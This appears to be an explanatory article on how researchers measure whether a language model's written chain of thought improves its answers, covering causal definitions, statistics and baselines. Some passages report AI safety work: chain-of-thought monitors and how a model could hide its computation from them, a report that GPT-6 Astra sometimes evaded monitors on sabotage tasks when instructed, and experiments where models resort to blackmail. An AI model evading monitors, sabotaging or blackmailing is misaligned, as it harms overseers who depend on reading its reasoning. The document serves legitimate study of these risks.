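# Measuring Whether a Language Model's Written Reasoning Improves Its Answers

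## What the comparison asks and why people make it

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text a user gives it, so it continues a question with an answer. Most current models write some reasoning first, from a line or two for an easy sum to many pages for a hard proof. Researchers call this text a chain of thought (CoT). To find out whether it improves the answers, they ask the model the same questions with and without reasoning before the answer, and compare how often the model succeeds. The difference, averaged over many questions, is the reasoning effect.

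### How a model produces text

A model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer word, a digit, a punctuation mark. The network takes in the whole sequence of tokens so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, how likely that token is to come next. The software around the network picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. One such run is a forward pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat a whole answer accordingly, as many copies of one network in a row, each taking in the tokens that the earlier copies produced. There are exceptions. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines many tokens together over repeated steps, usually 12 to 16 of them according to Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026),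 in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*

Because of this loop, text that the model has already written can change what comes next. The model processes its own earlier tokens in the same way as the tokens of the question. Once it has written "6 × 20 = 120", every later forward pass has the number 120 among its inputs. Tan (2023) points out in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* that an explanation written after an answer cannot have affected it, because the model had no access to those tokens when it answered.

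A reasoning prefix is a specific piece of reasoning text, placed between the question and the answer, that the model reads when it answers. The model usually writes the prefix itself, but researchers can run experiments by removing it, altering it, or replacing it with one written by another model or a person.

### Why written steps could help

Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the numbers from the layer below, transforms them and passes the result up. A layer can do a vast number of calculations at once, and it can draw on what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. But it cannot send a result back down, so a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as the model's working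 memory.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify the limit. They break a network down into elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, and find the longest series in which each operation depends on the result of the one before. Adding four numbers takes two such steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and their totals then combined; adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n*. By this count, one forward pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, contains at most 11,662 sequential steps at its maximum input length. For the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, the bound is 4,490. Of those steps, 4,370 are present at any input length, and each doubling of the input adds only eight, so a longer question barely raises the bound. The steps are elementary arithmetic inside the network, and the bound cannot be converted into the number of sums the model can do without written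 reasoning.

At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar count and give a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the number of values with which the network represents each token, S the length of the sequence in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while making the network sixteen times as wide adds only sixteen steps per layer. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning above a depth of 17,000, and little growth over recent years, with the Chinese model Kimi K3 as a late exception. Developers have instead obtained more sequential computation by having models write more. A hundred tokens of reasoning add a hundred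 forward passes, and each can build on the tokens that earlier passes produced.

Theoretical work shows that written reasoning can expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li and colleagues (2024) studied idealised transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Without a chain of thought, these can solve only problems in AC⁰, a narrow class that logic circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a logic circuit of T gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, a chain of thought also greatly raised accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each squaring needs the result of the last. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a number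 of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while a number that grows in proportion to the input length gives transformers real additional power on sequential problems.

These theorems describe what a transformer could do with written steps. They don't show whether a given model uses the steps it writes to answer a given question. A model may be able to solve a grade-school arithmetic problem in one forward pass, without needing written steps.

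The limit can also change. In a looped transformer, the same layers run several times within one forward pass, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts a news report that OpenAI used this technique in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Sheffield and colleagues equate a doubling with years of ordinary growth, so even a factor of two would be large. A finding about how much one model needs its written reasoning may therefore not hold for its successor.

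### From worked examples to reasoning models

In 2022 the usual way to get a language model to do a task was to put a few sample questions with answers before the real question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed the samples so that each answer showed its working, and the model then showed its working too. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after ordinary samples, but after samples with working it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

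With written reasoning, the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, according to figures reprinted in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). But Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered immediately. Accuracy was about the same as without reasoning when the prompt had the model give its reasoning after the answer, and no better when the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning.

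Kojima and colleagues showed that the worked samples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. Then they gave it the question and that reasoning, which now served as a reasoning prefix, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the next number as its answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Tan regards this version as the clearest evidence that producing a chain of thought helps, since worked samples may also teach the model something about the task in general.

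Developers then began training models to write extended reasoning before they answer or act. These are called reasoning models, and OpenAI and DeepSeek were among the first companies to publish them, in 2024 and 2025. The main training method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training process rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer and adjusts the network to make similar attempts more likely. Korbak and colleagues explain that the reward usually isn't based on the reasoning itself. Training then shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to the final answer. This is a reason to expect the reasoning to be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that it will help on any particular question.

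### The causal question

One GSM8K problem that Tan uses is about a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 berries and 67 loose ones. Suppose a model writes three lines: the clusters hold 6 × 20 = 120 berries, there are 67 more, and 120 + 67 = 187. Then it answers 187. The lines and the answer are all correct, but that doesn't show whether writing the lines helped the model get the answer right.

The written lines may have helped, perhaps because the model needed to write 120 before it could get to 187. But the model may just as well have been able to produce 187 straight after the question, in which case the lines changed nothing. Tan describes a version of this in which one internal process produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning does not cause the answer. Tan also suggests that the request to reason may steer the model towards patterns from training texts that happen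 to solve such problems more accurately. The request would then improve the answer, and the reasoning would be only a by-product.

Reading the chains more carefully does not show which of these accounts is right. Wei and colleagues examined 50 chains in which LaMDA 137B, an older Google model, had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in all but two. One would expect this result whether sound reasoning produced the answers or the network already had the solution and wrote it out before giving the answer.

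Judging whether written reasoning helped also requires knowing how the model does on the same problem when it must answer immediately. Strong models now do well under that condition. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis from September 2026, used a prompt that required the final answer as the first token. It reports that Astra scored 97% on gsm1k, a set of 1,205 grade-school math problems, and 77% on a set of competition math problems.

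Written reasoning could therefore raise Astra's success rate by at most three percentage points on the first set and 23 on the second. The same three lines could greatly help a model that fails most of the raspberry problems when it answers immediately.

### Who wants to know

Written reasoning takes extra time and money because every token requires a forward pass. A model that immediately answers "187" needs only a few passes. Writing 300 tokens of reasoning first adds 300 more, and the user has to wait for them. Anyone who runs a model on millions of questions has to decide which ones justify the expense, and a developer has to decide whether to get better answers from longer reasoning or from a different network. Hashim notes that looped transformers are commercially appealing partly because they get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

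Other people read the reasoning to learn what a model is doing. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors, automated systems that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. They say such signs might appear because the model cannot do the task without writing its reasoning down, or because it merely tends to write it down. The first reason is a stronger basis for monitoring, and comparing performance with and without written reasoning provides direct evidence about it. If a model succeeds at a harmful task only when it reasons in writing, the text must carry some of the information that the task requires. If it succeeds equally often without written reasoning, the network can do the necessary computation internally while the text looks harmless.

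OpenAI monitors its own models' chains of thought in this way. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes did so on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and infers that the risk may lie mostly in tasks that need little reasoning.

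Korbak and colleagues warn that even when a model needs the text, the text may be an incomplete record of its reasoning, and that a model could in principle use words in a sense no human reader would recognise. A reader can therefore ask three separate questions about the three raspberry lines.

- Did the text help? This asks whether the model would have succeeded less often without it, and the reasoning effect is the measure.
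- Does the text report what drove the answer? Researchers call this faithfulness, and it needs tests of its own. The lines might help the model and still leave out something else that influenced the result.
- Is the text a good explanation? Here the standard is whether a reader finds it correct, clear and useful, whatever part it played in producing the answer. The raspberry lines would teach a child how to solve the problem even if the model had settled on 187 before writing the first of them. A bare "120" in their place might help the model just as much, and the child would learn nothing from it.

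## The reasoning effect defined and estimated

The software around a language model usually picks each token at random, following the probabilities the network has computed, so the model can get the raspberry problem right on one run and wrong on the next. Its success on a question is a probability, and the reasoning effect is a difference between two such probabilities.

### One prefix and many

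For one question x and one reasoning prefix r, the definition is

effect(x, r) = P(success | x, r) − P(success | x, no reasoning)

The first term is the probability of a correct answer after the prefix r. The second term is the no-reasoning baseline for that question.

A model rarely writes the same reasoning twice. The next step is to average over the prefixes that the model writes by itself, counting each one as often as the model writes it:

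effect(x) = E_r[P(success | x, r)] − P(success | x, no reasoning)

E_r stands for that average. The mean of effect(x) over all the test cases is the reasoning effect.

Suppose a model solves the raspberry problem in 50% of runs when it answers without reasoning. When it reasons, 80% of prefixes are sound and lead to the right answer 95% of the time, while the other 20% contain an error and lead to it 10% of the time. The success rate with reasoning is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, so letting the model reason adds 28 percentage points. This is an average over prefixes, since a sound prefix adds 45 points and a faulty one takes away 40.

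A researcher who wants only the average can let the model reason and answer afresh many times, without measuring any prefix separately, because each run draws a new prefix in the right proportion. To measure one prefix, the researcher has to hold it fixed and sample many answers from it. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do something similar with partial chains in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. They define the "potential" of a partial chain as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer when it continues from there, and they estimate it from 128 continuations. If the true probability is 50%, the standard error of such an estimate (the typical size of its chance error) is 4.4 points, so two prefixes would have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to stand out clearly from chance.

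Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to support causal claims, because a reasoning model defines a distribution of possible chains. Their experiments also show two ways to divide a limited number of samples. To study individual sentences in a scenario where models resort to blackmail, they took 20 chains from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. To study how Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, decides whether to interview a job applicant, they generated 500 chains for each résumé but only one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions after the sentences in each group. This averaging gives an accurate estimate for the group, even though one continuation provides almost no information about an individual sentence.

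The effect of a prefix also depends on who wrote it. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other chains had effects near zero. When the model had produced the sentence at that point in its reasoning and the researchers had only selected it for its meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some targets the behaviour disappeared. Tests that use a researcher's text can therefore understate how much the model's own text influences its behaviour.

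Reasoning written by another model can also raise a model's accuracy. Bachmann and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B the opening part of reasoning chains written by a stronger model, GPT-OSS-20B, on competition problems from AIME 2025. As little as 20% of a chain clearly raised the small model's accuracy. The prefixes caused this gain, but Qwen3-0.6B would not have written them, so the gain is not an estimate of how much its own reasoning helps.

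### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe comparisons of this kind with two potential outcomes for each test case. Y₁ is 1 if the model would succeed with reasoning and 0 if it would fail, and Y₀ is defined the same way for an immediate answer. The effect in one case is Y₁ − Y₀, which can be 1, 0 or −1. The average of these values is the reasoning effect, an average treatment effect in which written reasoning is the treatment.

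Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, write it in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

ATE = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

Here X = 1 stands for the treatment, and "do" means that the researcher sets X instead of just observing it. When the researcher doesn't control how much a model writes, it will probably write more on hard questions. Comparing its long responses with its short ones might then show more errors in the long ones, even if the reasoning helped on every question. Setting X removes this distortion.

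Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without written reasoning, and the model retains nothing from the first run. If the software always picks the most probable token, the two runs show both potential outcomes for that question. In medicine, by contrast, a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody observes the other outcome.

When a model's answers are sampled randomly, a single run with reasoning and a single run without it can't show whether reasoning helped. If the model solves a question half the time in either condition, it will be right with reasoning and wrong without it in a quarter of all pairs of runs. Any one of those pairs looks just like a case in which reasoning corrected the answer. Many runs per condition would show that the two success rates are equal.

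Zhao and colleagues apply the same formula to single steps within a chain. X = 1 leaves a step intact, and X = 0 slightly alters the numbers in it. Their outcome is whether the model, made to answer right after that step, gives the same answer it gave after the full chain, even if that answer was wrong. They take the absolute value of each difference to measure how strongly a step influences the answer in either direction. Measuring whether reasoning *improves* answers requires keeping the sign of the difference.

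### What an average leaves out

The following success rates are invented.

| Question | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.575 | 0.4375 | +0.1375 |

The reasoning effect is 0.1375, or just under 14 points, but no question in the table has an effect near that size. Reasoning greatly improves the model's performance on question 2 and lowers it on question 3. Question 1 leaves little room for improvement, and question 4 is too hard for the model with or without reasoning. A model that gained 14 points on every question would have the same average, but a user would treat it differently. A user of the model in the table would benefit from finding out which questions resemble question 3 and having the model answer those without reasoning first.

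Dropping the signs would double the mean effect in the table to 0.2875. Chance error also inflates a mean of absolute values, because an estimate counts as positive whether it falls above or below zero.

*RLPR* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, uses another version. For one question and one prefix, it subtracts the probability of the reference answer without reasoning from its probability with reasoning, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. A harmful prefix therefore scores zero, the same as a useless one. The limit is meant to keep the training reward in a convenient range, and the paper reports that subtracting the baseline made training more stable. Using the same rule to summarize the table would give 0.2125 and hide the loss on question 3.

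The average also depends on the mix of questions. In a test set with 40 questions like number 2 and 60 like number 4, the reasoning effect is 32 points. With 10 and 90, it is 8 points, even though the model and its effect on each type of question are the same. A reported effect is therefore specific to a model and a test set, and comparing effects across test sets is not very informative unless the questions are similar in difficulty.

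### Needed, enough, or both

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of cases with reasoning and in 35% without. Reasoning may have made the difference in 45% of cases, but the same two rates are also compatible with quite different situations, as these counts per 100 cases show.

| Outcome | If reasoning never harms | If it harms as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Right only with reasoning | 45 | 65 |
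| Right either way | 35 | 15 |
| Right only without reasoning | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong either way | 20 | 0 |

Both columns have 80 successes with reasoning and 35 without, so the share of cases in which reasoning was both necessary and sufficient for success may be anywhere from 45% to 65%.

Tian and Pearl (2013) derive this range for the general case in *Probabilities of Causation*. They use three quantities that Pearl had defined earlier, which translate to written reasoning as follows.

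- The probability of necessity (PN): given that the model reasoned and was right, the probability that it would have been wrong without reasoning.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS): given that the model answered at once and was wrong, the probability that reasoning would have made it right.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS): the probability that the model would be right with reasoning and wrong without it.

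If p₁ is the success rate with reasoning and p₀ the rate without, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these limits without further data or assumptions. When the researcher sets the condition, dividing the limits by p₁ gives the range for PN, and dividing them by 1 − p₀ gives the range for PS. In the example, PN lies between 56% and 81% and PS between 69% and 100%. The lower limit for PN equals 1 − p₀/p₁, so it exceeds one half whenever the treatment more than doubles the rate. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this threshold to hold someone responsible for a disease.

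If reasoning never turns a right answer into a wrong one, PNS equals the plain difference, 45% in the example. This assumption is called monotonicity, and epidemiologists make the corresponding one when they suppose that exposure to a hazard never protects anyone. It is a poor assumption for written reasoning. Reasoning lowered accuracy in Kojima and colleagues' test of everyday knowledge, so it must have turned some right answers into wrong ones.

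The limits can also be narrowed if a study has measured relevant features of each case, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. For a language model, the natural feature to use is the question itself. In the four-question table, the mean rates of 0.575 and 0.4375 place PNS between 14% and 56%. Calculating the limits for each question and then averaging them narrows the range to between 21% and 34%. The remaining uncertainty would persist even if the researcher knew every question's success rates exactly, because no run takes place in both conditions.

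*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to shorten chains. The method first checks that the full chain leads to the correct answer. It then replaces each step in turn with an alternative and has a model write several continuations, which a second model scores. If they score well, the method drops the original step as unnecessary. With Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, one variant cut the average chain on the grade-school problems of GSM8K from 114 tokens to 27, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. With DeepSeek-V3 on the much harder AIME problems, chains shrank only from 2,439 tokens to 2,083 and accuracy stayed at 25%. The method uses the correct answers when it edits the chains, so these accuracy figures describe the edited chains, not how the model would perform by itself on new questions.

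Yu and colleagues offer two ways to estimate PNS from success rates. The first assumes monotonicity, which here means that corrupting a step never repairs a wrong answer. The second does not need that assumption but requires that the original chain always lead to the right answer (p₁ = 1). Both of Tian and Pearl's limits then equal 1 − p₀, so PNS is known exactly. In practice, though, the method accepts a chain after seeing it succeed, which does not show that it always succeeds. If a chain succeeds 60% of the time and its corrupted version 50%, the method would put PNS at 50%, but the true value could be as low as 10%. Errors this large may be uncommon, because a complete chain often determines the answer almost entirely.

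Yu and colleagues also compare a chain with an altered chain rather than with an immediate answer. A step can be unnecessary in their sense because the model can reach the answer through different written reasoning, even if it can't reach the answer without any.

### The bias from keeping successful prefixes

Developers often keep only the reasoning that led to a correct answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes STaR, a 2022 training method that has a model generate reasoning and then trains it only on the chains that end in the correct answer. This selection makes sense for training, but it produces a biased sample for measuring the reasoning effect.

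In the raspberry example, eight in ten prefixes led to a correct answer 95% of the time, and the other two led to one 10% of the time. Suppose a researcher lets the model reason and answer, keeps only the prefixes from runs that ended correctly, and samples new answers from each. This removes nearly all the faulty prefixes, because they seldom led to a correct answer. The kept prefixes succeed 92.8% of the time on average, compared with 78% for all prefixes, so the apparent gain over the 50% baseline grows from 28 points to about 43.

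The general rule is short. If p is the success rate of a prefix, then

mean of p among kept prefixes = mean of p + (variance of p) / (mean of p)

The bias is larger when the prefixes differ more in how often they lead to success, and it can make reasoning appear to help when it has no average effect. Suppose a question has a 50% baseline, and half of the prefixes lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Reasoning has no average effect on this question, but the success rate among the kept prefixes is 82%, which looks like a gain of 32 points.

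A theorem by Bachmann and colleagues describes the same bias token by token. Let f be the probability of success after some part of the chain, and let p₁(c) and p₀(c) be the probabilities that the next token is c in runs that will end correctly and in runs that won't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of success after token c is

f′ = f p₁(c) / (f p₁(c) + (1 − f) p₀(c))

Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average of f′ over correct runs is at least f, because tokens that go with success are more common in those runs. The average potential of a correct chain therefore never falls as the chain gets longer, which they take to reflect the idea that a chain of thought accumulates evidence. But weighting each f′ by its denominator, the overall probability of token c, shows that the average over all runs is exactly f at every point. The rise comes entirely from leaving out the runs that failed,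 and it would appear in any chain whose text merely correlates with the eventual answer.

Before the first token, the potential is the success rate of a model that is about to reason from scratch, not the no-reasoning baseline. From there, it tracks whether a particular chain is going better or worse than the model's usual attempts. Even chains that end well do go worse for stretches. Across six models on AIME 2024, Bachmann and colleagues found that only 15% to 45% of the successful chains on difficult questions had a steadily rising potential.

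*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives direct evidence that prefixes from correct runs differ from those of incorrect runs. Its method cuts a chain of thought partway through and has the model generate the rest again. The model reaches its original answer again more often when that answer was correct than when it was wrong, regularly enough that the paper uses repetition as a sign of a reliable answer. Sampling only prefixes from correct runs therefore selects for prefixes that are unusually likely to lead back to the same answer.

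A study can reasonably sample only correct responses when its question is about correct responses. For each combination of model and dataset, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) took 50 random responses in which the model had been correct, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or inserted a mistake into it, and recorded whether the answer changed. Because every sampled response was originally correct, an edit can only lower accuracy, and the sample excludes cases in which the reasoning led the model to a wrong answer. The design suits the probability of necessity, which concerns only cases where the model reasoned and was right. The paper separately measured accuracy with and without reasoning to estimate the average effect.

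### The difference in log-probability

Some researchers subtract logarithms of probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use this version to train models on ordinary text. The model writes a short thought c before it predicts the next token of a document, and the reward is

reward(c) = log P(next token | text, c) − log P(next token | text)

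The baseline probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the network whose input doesn't include the thought. The method needs no answer key because the document contains the next token. The average reward over possible next tokens equals the drop in cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

A difference of logarithms depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. A prefix that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 1% multiplies it by ten and scores 2.30 in natural logarithms. A prefix that raises it from 10% to 90% scores 2.20. The first prefix scores slightly higher, although it adds less than one success per hundred attempts and the second adds eighty. The log version is useful for detecting that a prefix contains relevant information long before the model can use it reliably, but it does not measure how many more questions the model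 gets right.

Log-probabilities and probabilities also average differently. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average of the log-probabilities over thoughts is never higher than the logarithm of the average probability. The gap can be wide enough to reverse the result. If four prefixes in ten were faulty in the raspberry example instead of two, the success rate with reasoning would be 61%, still 11 points above the baseline. But the mean log-probability of the right answer would fall from −0.69 without reasoning to −0.95 with it, because a few very low probabilities greatly reduce the mean on a log scale. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same reasoning helps if one reports a log-probability difference and the other a success-rate difference.

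### Telling an effect from chance

Suppose a researcher puts 1,000 questions to a model once in each condition, with these invented results.

| | Right without reasoning | Wrong without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right with reasoning | 430 | 80 |
| Wrong with reasoning | 20 | 470 |

The model gets 51% right with reasoning and 45% without, a gap of 6 points. Treating the two percentages as if they came from unrelated sets of questions gives a standard error of

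√((0.51 × 0.49 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 1000) ≈ 2.2 points

The gap is then 2.7 standard errors. But both percentages come from the same questions, and most of the chance error lies in which questions happened to be in the test. An unusually easy set raises both percentages and leaves the gap much as it was. A paired analysis therefore works with the difference on each question, which is +1 for 80 questions, −1 for 20 and 0 for the remaining 900:

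√((0.10 − 0.06²) / 1000) ≈ 1.0 point

The same gap is now 6.1 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval shrinks from between 1.6 and 10.4 points to between 4.1 and 7.9.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis whenever two models have answered the same questions, and the same argument applies to one model in two conditions. Pairing helps more when the same questions are hard in both conditions. In the example they largely are, with a correlation of 0.81 between scores in the two conditions. If reasoning helped mostly on questions the model otherwise fails, and hurt on others, the correlation would be lower and pairing would help less.

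A permutation test gives the same result without a formula for the standard error. It randomly swaps the labels "with" and "without" on each question, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. Swapping labels can change the gap only on the 100 questions with differing results. A split as uneven as 80 to 20 would arise by chance about once in a billion tries. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for such tests. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores of nine models on the knowledge test MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

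Sampling several answers per question reduces the part of the error that comes from random token choice. In one of Miller's examples, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance of the measured score by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the paired standard error on a test of 164 questions at about 4 points with one answer per question and 1 to 2 points after averaging over several.

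When the model answers without reasoning and the answer is a single token, the network's probability for that token is the success rate, so the researcher can read it off without sampling. This doesn't work with reasoning, where the probability depends on which chain the model writes. Miller also warns against making the model less random to get steadier scores. In one of his examples, this alone raises the average score from 67% to 75%, so doing it in only one condition would create a spurious effect.

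Ten questions with 100 chains each make 1,000 runs but only ten independent questions, so a formula that assumes 1,000 independent questions will give a standard error that is far too small. The same problem arises when several questions are about one passage of text. On DROP, a reading test of that kind, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The usual remedy is to treat each group of related results as a unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases of them. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

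Miller gives a formula for the number of questions an experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₀²/K₀) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the true effect from question to question, σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances due to randomness in the answers under the two conditions, and K₁ and K₀ are the numbers of answers per question. With plausible values and no answer noise, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. With 198 questions and a realistic amount of noise, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

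The requirements change near the top of the scale, because few questions can have different results with and without reasoning. On gsm1k, GPT-6 Astra failed only about 36 of the 1,205 questions without reasoning. If reasoning corrected all of them and caused no new errors, the gap would be 3 points, or six standard errors. If it corrected 24 and caused 12 new errors, the same number of results would change, but the gap would be only 1 point, or two standard errors.

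## The condition without reasoning

Researchers can stop a model from reasoning in several ways, which can give different baseline success rates for the same model on the same questions. Some methods let a little reasoning into the reply, which raises the baseline. Others put the model in a situation so unlike its training that it does worse than it could. Either error changes the measured effect of reasoning by the same amount.

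### Ways to stop a model from reasoning

The simplest way to get an answer without written reasoning is to instruct the model to leave it out. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) told models to answer math problems immediately, with only the number and no explanation. This method can be used with any model and requires no extra setup, but a model can ignore the instruction.

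Greenblatt therefore put ten other problems from the same set before each problem, formatted as an earlier conversation in which the model had replied to each with only an answer. Wei and colleagues' ordinary examples, which left out the working, served the same purpose in 2022. Examples convey the format more reliably than an instruction, but the model may also learn something about the problems from them. If the model sees ten examples when it answers immediately and none when it reasons, the two conditions differ in more than the reasoning.

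A researcher can also write the start of the model's reply. If the reply already begins with "Answer:", the next token will normally belong to the answer. Greenblatt did this with Anthropic's models. The other models he tested did not support this, so he put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message instead. That is not quite equivalent, because the model then starts its own reply and can write something else before the answer.

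Reasoning models usually write their reasoning between two special markers and give the answer after the closing one. With an open-weight model, a researcher can supply both markers with nothing between them, so the model starts at the point where it would normally answer. How well it answers depends partly on whether its training included empty reasoning blocks like this. If it didn't, the model has always had reasoning to draw on at that point, and its score may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. The model can also still work through the problem after the closing marker.

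Many companies offer a setting that turns reasoning off. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) used it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, together with prompts for a direct answer. The prompts matter because the setting removes only the separate reasoning text. A model can still write out its working in the visible reply, as models did in 2022 when users asked them to think step by step. Greenblatt makes this distinction about a paper that tested repeated questions with reasoning turned off. The models in that paper could still write text before the answer, so its results and his are about different conditions.

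### Reasoning that slips through

Suppose that a share q of the runs that should contain no reasoning do contain some, and that these slips are equally common on all questions. With p₁ for the success rate with reasoning and p₀ for the true rate without it, the researcher measures

baseline = (1 − q) p₀ + q p₁

effect = (1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a model's true success rates are 80% with reasoning and 35% without, but it reasons anyway in a fraction q of the runs meant to exclude reasoning. If q is one fifth, the measured baseline is 44% and the measured effect is 36 points instead of 45. A researcher who counts these runs can correct for them by dividing the measured effect by 1 − q. But models may well reason anyway more often on hard questions, where reasoning helps most, and then this correction is too small. Discarding these runs creates a different error, because the baseline then comes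 from easier questions than the success rate with reasoning.

When the answer is a number, written reasoning is easy to detect because any other text in the reply breaks the rule. The September 2026 analysis of GPT-6 Astra was stricter still and required the final answer as the first token. Reasoning is harder to detect in longer answers. A model that writes a program can reason in the comments, in text that the program prints, or in lines of code that do nothing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and colleagues, 2026) used a separate prompt for each benchmark and restricted the form of the output. On one set of command-line tasks, its prompt prohibited comments, explanatory text inside the code, and planning inside print statements or variables.

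Even a model that follows all these rules gets some help from what it writes. After writing ten lines of a program, it can build on them in the eleventh, much as it would build on written reasoning. An agent that issues a series of commands can likewise build on the result of each. These tasks have no clear boundary between answering and reasoning in writing, and Ward and colleagues base their main results on questions with short answers.

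### Memorised answers

A model that has seen a question and its answer in training may recall the answer without reasoning. This contamination raises the baseline. If the model has memorised a share m of the answers and gets those questions right in both conditions, the measured effect is 1 − m times the effect on the other questions. For example, if 40% of the answers are memorised, a 50-point effect on the other questions becomes a 30-point effect overall.

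Greenblatt found signs of memorisation in three popular sources of competition math problems: the MATH dataset, past papers of the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and those of AIME, a harder contest that students qualify for through the AMC. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, answered 80% to 90% of these problems correctly and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. A model that has to work out its answers should fail more often as problems get harder, so a flat success rate is strong evidence of memorisation.

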